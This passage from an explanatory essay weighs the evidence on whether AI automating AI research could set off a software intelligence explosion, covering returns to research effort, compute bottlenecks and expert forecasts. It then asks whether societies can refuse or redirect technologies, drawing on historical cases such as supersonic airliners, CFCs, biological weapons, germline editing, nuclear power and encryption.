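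METR has also measured how much progress AI agents make as spending on them rises. Programmers compete to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible, and METR estimated from interviews with them that each further 1 per cent of speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. AI agents found their first improvements for less, but almost stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where agents quickly take the low ones but can't reach the rest. The result comes from a single run on one small problem, so it may not hold elsewhere. If it does, a laboratory can't speed up research indefinitely just by running more copies of the same model.

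### Faster progress with more of everything

Progress in model capabilities has sped up on at least one measure. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. Chan and his co-authors extend that trend and find that by mid-2028 AI would be able to complete research projects lasting several months.

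AI help with research probably didn't start this acceleration, though it may have helped sustain it. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, only in February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that studies from around that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster.

The most obvious candidate explanation is that companies were spending more. The test for self-sustaining acceleration holds the numbers of people and chips fixed, but both have grown quickly. Between 2023 and 2025, staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold each year. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

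The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how much these chips contribute. A model's score rises by about 15 points when the computing power used to train it increases tenfold, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they add about 7 points, while four to five times as much computing power adds 9 or 10. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation by Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, likewise attributes half of recent progress to computing power and half to better software.

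If companies stopped adding chips, AI would have to make algorithms improve more than twice as fast to keep capabilities rising at their present rate. A laboratory could have a strong feedback loop in its software without its models improving any faster.

### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure whether the loop is strong enough. Acceleration sustains itself in their model if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

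r × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

In this calculation, r is the return to research effort, which includes computing power as well as people. A unit of algorithmic progress is an increase in efficiency by a factor of e (about 2.7), which makes the growth rates easier to compare.

They take r to be 1 because they put the growth of both algorithmic efficiency and research effort at threefold a year. From Epoch's data they estimate that each unit of algorithmic progress adds 6.5 ECI points. The remaining number, the proportional increase in research effort from each extra ECI point, therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

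The actual effect seems smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. If 3.7 Sonnet gave researchers no benefit and AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, then each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers almost 12 times as productive.

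Nine per cent is probably too high. It relies on people's estimates of their own productivity, and using METR's range of 1.4 to 2 times lowers it to between 2 and 4 per cent. It also treats a gain in researchers' productivity as an equal gain in research effort, though research needs computers too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort by only about 59 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

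But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Researchers might have become 1.4 times as productive over the first ten points, then reached four times their starting productivity over the last six. In that case, each of the last six points raised productivity by about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

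The threshold is uncertain because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. The table keeps research effort tripling each year and changes only the estimated rate of improvement, using figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected from other studies.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
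| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Initial training, the estimate in the calculation | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| All of model development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| All of model development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, and a fourfold gain in research effort would pass it. The growth of research effort is also partly a guess, because Cunningham and colleagues don't know how laboratories divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. They also left out the rapid growth in the use of agents. Including it would raise their estimate of the growth of research effort, which would lower r and raise the threshold again.

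Their conclusion that AI progress has not become self-sustaining is still the more likely one. These data contradict it only if one combines the highest estimate of algorithmic progress with a generous reading of what Anthropic's staff said about themselves, or assumes that most of the gain came from the last few models. But the calculation can't rule out either possibility. They call it very rough and say they have almost no evidence about how much each ECI point adds to research effort.

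### How good are the estimates of r?

Cunningham and colleagues calculated r by dividing one growth rate by another. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to estimate it more carefully in *Estimating Idea Production*, and their best case was the chess program Stockfish. Its developers record exactly how much each version improves, and those improvements can be converted into efficiency, since a gain of about 100 Elo points is worth as much as doubling the computer's speed. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of test games on the network where volunteers try out proposed changes.

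They found an r of 0.825 for 2013 to 2024, with a standard error of 0.15. Taken at face value, this implies that fully automated research on Stockfish would slow down over time, but the data are also consistent with a value slightly above 1. The estimate may not measure quite the right thing for AI, because tests run on computers, and the number of tests therefore reflects computing power at least as much as people's ideas.

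Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got higher estimates of r for AI research itself. They compared growth in the number of people who had published papers in three subfields with growth in algorithmic efficiency. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration after full automation. But the 90 per cent intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one excludes values below 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise.

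Chan and his co-authors use these estimates to calculate how fast an explosion could be. Their averages for the exponents in Jones's equation are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as they assume, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

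A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas economists expect less than twice as much. A likely explanation is that something else, most obviously the researchers' computing power, was growing along with their number, and the estimate of λ includes its effects.

This matters even if the estimate of r is right, because the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, β is about 0.43, and each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by only 12 per cent. By the same method, progress takes about three years to become ten times as fast instead of a year and a half, and software has to improve about a millionfold in that time instead of a few hundredfold. The longer the improvement has to continue, the more likely it is to reach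 some limit first.

More years of the same data wouldn't necessarily help. When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, the data can't be used to separate their effects. Erdil and colleagues found this problem in the figures Bloom and his co-authors used for the whole American economy. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data held only about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. Bloom's conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find therefore depends on the reasonable assumption that research causes progress, which those figures alone don't establish.

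The estimates of r for AI could be too high or too low. They come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some apparent software progress may have depended on bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. But most of the estimates cover only a model's initial training and leave out later improvements, such as further training on specific skills or better tools, which would make the true r higher. Counting authors could bias the estimates in either direction, because useful ideas also come from neighbouring fields.

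There is also a conceptual problem, because algorithms can make AI cheaper to run or more capable. The estimates measure how efficiently laboratories train models, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently the trained models run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models the two effects separately. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. If that share is 20 per cent and falls by half a per cent for each 1 per cent improvement in technology, doubling the level of technology reduces it to about 14 per cent. Separating the effects makes the question clearer, but nobody yet has good measurements of either, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

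Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They argue that once AI can do all the research, software could plausibly improve faster and faster even if the hardware never changed. They expect that long experiments and training runs would not prevent this, because better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past and could keep shortening them. Whether they can be shortened enough depends on how large experiments have to be.

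### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments, though better judgment about what to test might make up for a shortage. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough that the usual test applies, and r above 1 leads to acceleration. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits research effort, however much labour there is.

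Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If firms can easily substitute one for the other, they should have used far more computing power per researcher, and they did. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

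They then tried a model in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Computing power got cheaper, but those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

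Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct data on how much computing power each company used for research. They relied on a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which final training runs used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing and experiments used the rest.

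Their result depends on the assumption that the ratio is constant, whatever its size. With a fixed ratio, the number of large experiments each company can run never changes, so the data can't show the effect of changing it. The near-zero estimate may therefore come largely from this assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

The more optimistic estimate is fragile too. Whitfill and Wu write that all their checks gave similar results, but when they calculated computing prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is under 1, the threshold below which a shortage of chips can stop an intelligence explosion, although the margin of error includes 1.

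Even if chips do limit research, they might not do so soon. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case in which σ is about 0.83. With unlimited superintelligent labour and no new chips, progress would still become about 30 times as fast before its pace levelled off, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. If labour and chips start with equal weight, the largest possible increase in research effort is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which gives that 30-fold figure but falls to twofold for a σ of 0.5 and to 8 per cent for a σ of 0.1. An explosion that compresses years of progress into months can therefore happen with σ below 1, but only if σ is fairly close to 1.

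One critic told Davidson that the formula doesn't fit history. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by a factor of many thousands, so if σ were well below 1, one of the two should have become a severe bottleneck long ago. Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple formula, but a weaker one to the version in which researchers need nearly full-size experiments, because the number of those experiments has changed much less.

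Evidence about algorithms suggests that large experiments do matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important improvements bring large gains only in large models. One example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Companies that kept building bigger models became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those working at small scale gained far less. An improvement of this kind may look unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory short of chips might fail to notice it, as well as benefit less from it.

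Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T. Suppose instead that it equals T times the smaller of A and T. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000 under either formula. If AI researchers then improve the algorithms ten thousandfold while computing power stays the same, capability rises to 100 million under the usual formula but stays at 10,000 under the other.

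An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), allowed for the possibility that new algorithms make models benefit more from scale, but concluded that this effect had contributed very little. Cunningham and colleagues side with Gundlach and consider the evidence conclusive that algorithmic progress has favoured large models.

But this dependence on scale may reflect what companies were looking for. They expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well with more chips and little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Researchers can also predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and might learn to do so more accurately. So past dependence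 on scale is evidence that a shortage of chips would slow progress at first, but not that it would stop research that had adapted to the shortage.

Experiments inside a laboratory could settle more of this than further analysis of old data. A company could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running a cheaper version with AI agents in place of the extra staff, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the chips or both.

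### What researchers expect

Chan and his co-authors conclude from much of the same evidence that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible and deserves urgent attention. They think AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They accept that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

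Their case depends partly on how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. Models in a benchmark of AI research used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. This assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will need no more computing power than today's. The estimate also doesn't measure how much these researchers would add, and the agents in METR's NanoGPT test stopped producing useful ideas after a few thousand dollars' worth of work.

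They are careful about the individual obstacles. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say there is no direct evidence on whether slow steps, such as training runs that can last three months or more, would hold progress back. They think a lack of data might matter less in AI research than in fields such as biology. They are bolder about diminishing returns, saying the evidence suggests these would not prevent an explosion. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support, since two of the three intervals for r include values well below 1.

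The paper's conclusions carry weight because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. But the assessment is not independent, since Davidson and Eth are also authors and produced part of the evidence.

Researchers in general are divided, and where they work seems to matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 had some technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen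 distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had watched confident objections repeatedly turn out to be wrong. Sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate, and several academics said that taking the subject seriously could damage their reputation. These explanations are plausible, but they don't show which group is right.

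These numbers don't measure how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found by searching for papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They also defined an intelligence explosion for participants as a process that leads to exponential growth in capabilities and eventually needs no human help, so someone could have agreed that an explosion was likely while expecting AI to keep improving at a constant percentage rate. The interviews also took place before most of the rise in automation that Anthropic has reported.

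Forecasts with precise questions are rarer. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 8 per cent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent probability that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. These forecasts do not necessarily conflict, because a system could take over all the research and still find improvements no faster than people do now.

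## Can societies refuse or redirect a technology?

Societies have refused some technologies, delayed others for decades and steered a few towards different designs. It is much less clear that they could refuse one that promised overwhelming wealth or power. Vinge thought they couldn't, but he offered no historical cases. Philosophers, economists and historians have debated the question since the 1950s, citing cases on both sides.

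### Technique, drift and competition

In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, the sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that modern people had lost control of what he called "technique". He meant all rationally developed methods of doing things as efficiently as possible, including filing systems as well as power stations. He thought that people who compare methods only by their results aren't really choosing between them, and that once surgeons can perform a previously impossible operation, they perform it. He also thought technique causes its own growth, because each method creates problems that only more technique can solve. For example, cars cause traffic jams, which create work for traffic engineers.

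Ellul's conclusion requires people to agree on what counts as efficient. Concorde was the fastest way for a passenger to cross the Atlantic and one of the most expensive, so nobody could use efficiency alone to decide whether to build it.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner took much from Ellul in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), but he blamed people more than Ellul did for the loss of control. He described technological "drift", in which many people each make sensible decisions but nobody considers the combined result. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they already have. For instance, an electricity company that has built too many power stations may advertise to persuade customers to use more power.

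Winner thought modern societies neglect their inventions much as Victor Frankenstein, in Mary Shelley's novel, abandons his creature as soon as it is alive. If neglect is the problem, people can correct it. Winner wanted the public to take part in designing technologies, and he suggested disconnecting some of them on purpose to learn how much people depended on them. In the first section's terms, both Winner and Ellul describe technology as undirected, but Ellul also comes close to describing it as unstoppable. Believing that technology is unstoppable can help make it so, because people who think they have no choice have little reason to demand a vote. Dotson (2015) examined this belief as an obstacle to democratic control.

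In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) defended the narrower claim that technologies of production follow a roughly fixed sequence. For example, nobody could have built a nuclear power station before mastering electricity. He offered three kinds of evidence: independent inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time, most advances are small steps, and many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do in 25 or 50 years. The third is weak because scientists' willingness to make predictions doesn't show that those predictions would be accurate.

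His explanation for the sequence is more persuasive. Inventors need knowledge, but they also need other industries to be skilled enough. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-powered toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large iron cylinders accurate enough to fit a piston, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make them even in the eighteenth century.

Even if technologies develop in a fixed order, a society may not take the next step. Interchangeable parts, which let a factory assemble a product without filing each piece to fit, appeared first in France and then independently in England, but caught on in neither country. They succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions to hinder them. Heilbroner therefore called his view "soft determinism". He thought technology seemed autonomous mainly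 because capitalism had unleashed technical change before societies had developed institutions to guide it, and that the problem would last until public control became far stronger. On this view, technology is autonomous only to a degree, and political institutions can make it less so.

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism, by which societies might lose the ability to refuse or redirect a technology even if their institutions worked well. Societies compete for wealth and security, and those that adopt more effective technologies, and the institutions that go with them, tend to grow, conquer their rivals or attract imitators. Over time, most people live in societies that adopted these technologies and institutions, whether or not anybody wanted the result.

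Countries that adopt a technology could come to produce most of the world's output even if no country that refused it changes its mind. Suppose ten countries have economies of equal size. Nine refuse a technology and grow by 1 per cent a year, while the tenth adopts it and grows by 3 per cent. The tenth country's share of total output rises from 10 per cent to 44 per cent after a century, and after about 112 years it produces more than the other nine combined. If the technology added only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, overtaking them would take about 2,200 years. But if the nine together restricted trade with the tenth severely enough to reduce its growth by more than 2 points, it would grow faster by refusing the technology too.

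Competition also has to reach a society before it can have this effect. In the seventeenth century Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted the manufacture of guns and closed the country to most foreigners. Historians disagree about how far Japan gave up guns, but for two centuries it had little need of better weapons because it was at peace and no strong rival threatened it. American warships arrived in 1853, and twenty years later a new Japanese government was conscripting a modern army.

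### Do inventions arrive when their parts are ready?

Simultaneous invention might show that nobody decides which inventions appear. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In a passage that Kelly quotes in *What Technology Wants*, they suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples, according to an essay by the writer Brian Potter excerpted in *(Roughly) Daily* (2025). Merton argued that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. One of his examples, given in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death and that other scientists made again.

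According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about what counts as the same discovery. One entry in their list credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin, who lived about eighteen centuries apart. Even a perfect list of repeated discoveries could not show how common they are, because it would leave out discoveries made by only one person.

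Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that estimate how often researchers independently make the same discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in a shared database, separate teams had worked on the same thing in 2.9 per cent of cases. The rate for patents seems far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US Patent Office decided only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with some 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

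Clancy used these rates to estimate what would happen if an inventor gave up. If the chance of somebody else publishing the idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody will do so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. But important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10 per cent, the chance that it stays undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12 per cent. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but it may rise or fall. Still, a higher rate for important ideas would explain why there are long lists of simultaneous discoveries despite the low average rate, because people compile those lists from famous discoveries.

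Periods of isolation suggest that science can take different routes for decades. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. When contact resumed around 1990, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on the kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years. An invention can also be possible long before anyone thinks of it. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them.

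Merton's account leaves more room for choice than his followers sometimes suggest. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators attend to the problem. Social needs help to direct that attention, so a society that stops funding a line of research can delay a discovery even if the knowledge and tools are ready. *Are technologies inevitable* similarly argues that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of inventions, but that the major kinds of technology would probably appear eventually.

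Simultaneous invention is good evidence that stopping one inventor rarely stops an important invention, but it does little to show that a society has to use the invention.

### "The future of AI is already written"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue for the stronger conclusion. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers may delay the water but can't keep it from reaching the bottom. Their argument has four steps:

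1. People discover technologies in an order that physics and earlier inventions largely determine. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and the Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracies after more than 10,000 years apart.
2. Societies can restrict a technology if they have a substitute that works about as well. They can't give up one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.
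3. AI that replaces workers will offer such an advantage over AI that assists them. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.
4. Somebody will therefore build it, and others can only choose whether to help or wait.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that societies with the right ingredients often don't invent or use the same things. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but had no carts. Historians often explain this by their lack of draught animals, but Drago points out that people can push carts or wheelbarrows themselves. This is a fair but not decisive objection to the first step. Spain conquered the Aztecs within three years of Cortés's arrival, and carts followed, much as Dafoe's mechanism would predict.

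Drago also objects that the argument is unfalsifiable. If people give up a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say its advantage was too small, and if a technology hasn't arrived yet, they can say not enough time has passed. They respond similarly to human cloning, which they accept as an apparent counterexample, by arguing that it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only one generation. That reply is reasonable, and the example of the ten countries shows why. But to make their general claim testable, they would have to state in advance how large an advantage is irresistible, and within how many years.

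Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as their main example of a technology that nobody could refuse. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many others could build them. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Several countries held back partly because the United States had promised to defend them, which gave them a substitute of a kind. The history supports Barnett and colleagues' claim that humanity as a whole has not given up a decisive weapon, but not the idea that every country has to acquire one.

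Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it became cheap enough to compete. This fits the evidence that costs fall partly because people buy more of a product. It also shows that technology can be redirected without anyone giving up an advantage, since buyers eventually preferred the alternative on price. Drago thinks a similar effort could keep AI that assists people competitive for a long time, but nobody knows whether it would close the gap in scale that Barnett and colleagues describe.

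He is less persuasive when he argues that people who believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it. Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want automation to come sooner, and a company can recruit people to speed up something it expects to happen anyway.

Other replies accept more of the determinism. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, identifies as a technological determinist but complains that the essay devotes only a paragraph and a half to its claim that full automation will turn out well. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. Both replies distinguish between whether a technology will arrive and what people do with it, which the essay's fourth step largely fails to do. Barnett and colleagues themselves concede that people can delay or regulate technologies, so people have more options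 than helping or waiting.

### Bicycles, synthetic petrol and Moore's law

Historians and sociologists who study particular machines usually find more room for social choice than people who study technology over centuries. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle to argue that social groups help decide what counts as a working machine. In the 1870s athletic young men rode the penny-farthing, whose huge front wheel made it fast but made falls dangerous, and they enjoyed the risk. Many women and older men simply considered it unsafe, so no single test could show which design worked best.

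The air-filled tyre had a similar history. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't consider vibration a problem, and they laughed at the tyre. When riders using it began to win races, the sportsmen had their own reason to want it. By the end of the 1890s, manufacturers had settled on the low bicycle with a chain and air tyres.

A determinist could answer that all these groups ended up with much the same bicycle, and that racing selected it. Dafoe suggests that both sides can be right because they work at different scales. A historian who follows one workshop for ten years sees designers arguing over alternatives, while a historian who compares countries over two centuries sees competition removing most of those alternatives.

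Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, thought the answer also depends on a technology's age. He argued that society shapes a young technological system, but that the system gains "momentum" as it acquires factories, trained staff and people whose careers depend on it. One of his examples was the German chemical company BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia by combining hydrogen and nitrogen at high pressure. After the war its engineers looked for other uses for their skills, and moved on to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. By 1933 BASF's successor, IG Farben, had invested heavily in synthetic petrol, but this cost far more than ordinary petrol, so the company needed a guaranteed buyer. It signed a contract with Hitler's new government, which wanted fuel that an enemy could not blockade.

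Early decisions matter because a technology is easy to change before it gains momentum, but people make them when they know least about its effects. By the time they know the effects, change has become expensive. The British writer David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980.

Momentum can also come from shared expectations. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that Moore's law was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because firms believed in it and planned to meet it. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and measuring equipment from different companies at the same time. If they all expect the next generation in two years, each has to be ready by then or lose its customers, and none gains much by being ready earlier. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published this schedule in "roadmaps", which listed what it would need from suppliers and when. The roadmaps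 later became international, and the last one appeared in 2016.

On this account, the line on Kurzweil's chart is steady partly because people worked to meet a schedule. Expecting an advance was not enough to produce it, though. Intel planned to start mass production with an important new manufacturing process around 2016, but took until 2019 because it couldn't get the process to work reliably. Airlines and governments in the 1960s also expected supersonic passenger flight to become common, but it never did.

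### Six attempts at restraint

**Supersonic airliners.** In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner after a campaign against its cost and noise. Two years later American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land, which confined Concorde's supersonic flying mostly to ocean routes. Airlines had reserved more than 70 Concordes, but nearly all the airlines withdrew. The ban lasted more than half a century, until President Trump ordered regulators in June 2025 to repeal it. It lasted partly because few airlines wanted to fly supersonic over land. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and most travellers preferred a cheaper ticket. Supersonic travel might have remained rare even without the ban.

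**Chlorofluorocarbons** (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and in 1978 the United States banned most aerosols that contained them. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first required large cuts, and later amendments ended almost all production by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 elsewhere.

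Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and its ban on CFCs has largely held. A few large companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes instead. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer members to switch. Cheating was hard to hide, because CFCs mix into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The treaty changed the chemicals used in refrigerators, and people kept their refrigerators throughout.

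President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a convention banning such weapons took effect in 1975. The United States gave up little, because it already had nuclear weapons, and germs were slow, unpredictable and cheap enough for poorer enemies to copy. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. The American government still accuses Russia and North Korea of having biological weapons programmes.

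The convention therefore failed to prevent weapons development for its first seventeen years, although neither superpower used the weapons in war. Other governments found it hard to prove that development was continuing, because a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

**Human germline editing** means changing the genes of an embryo so that the resulting person can pass the changes on. Around 70 countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and since 2015 Congress has prevented American regulators from considering applications for trials. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Apart from a third child from the same project, nobody has credibly announced another such birth.

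The ban's record is short, since researchers first edited human embryos only in 2015. The ban has also been easier to maintain because the method still risks unintended changes and most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by selecting among unedited embryos. In late 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. If it could, the ban will be harder to maintain.

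Countries have decided separately whether to use nuclear power. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against opening a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power in the early 2000s, postponed the closures, then sped them up after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and shut its last three reactors in 2023. The United States never banned new reactors, but utilities cancelled roughly a hundred orders from the 1970s onwards as costs rose, electricity demand grew more slowly than they expected and regulators tightened safety rules. France came to generate most of its electricity from nuclear power, and China has built dozens of reactors.

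Barnett and colleagues are right that substitutes made it easier to refuse nuclear power, since Austria and Germany could burn coal and gas or import electricity. But a substitute can be worse in ways its price doesn't show. Coal causes far more air pollution than nuclear power, so a society can succeed in refusing a technology and still regret it.

The US government tried to control strong encryption and failed. US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the Internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters of PGP also printed its source code as a book, because exporting a book was legal and readers abroad could scan the pages. In 1993 the government proposed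 the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Few people bought it. In 2000 the government dropped most of the export restrictions.

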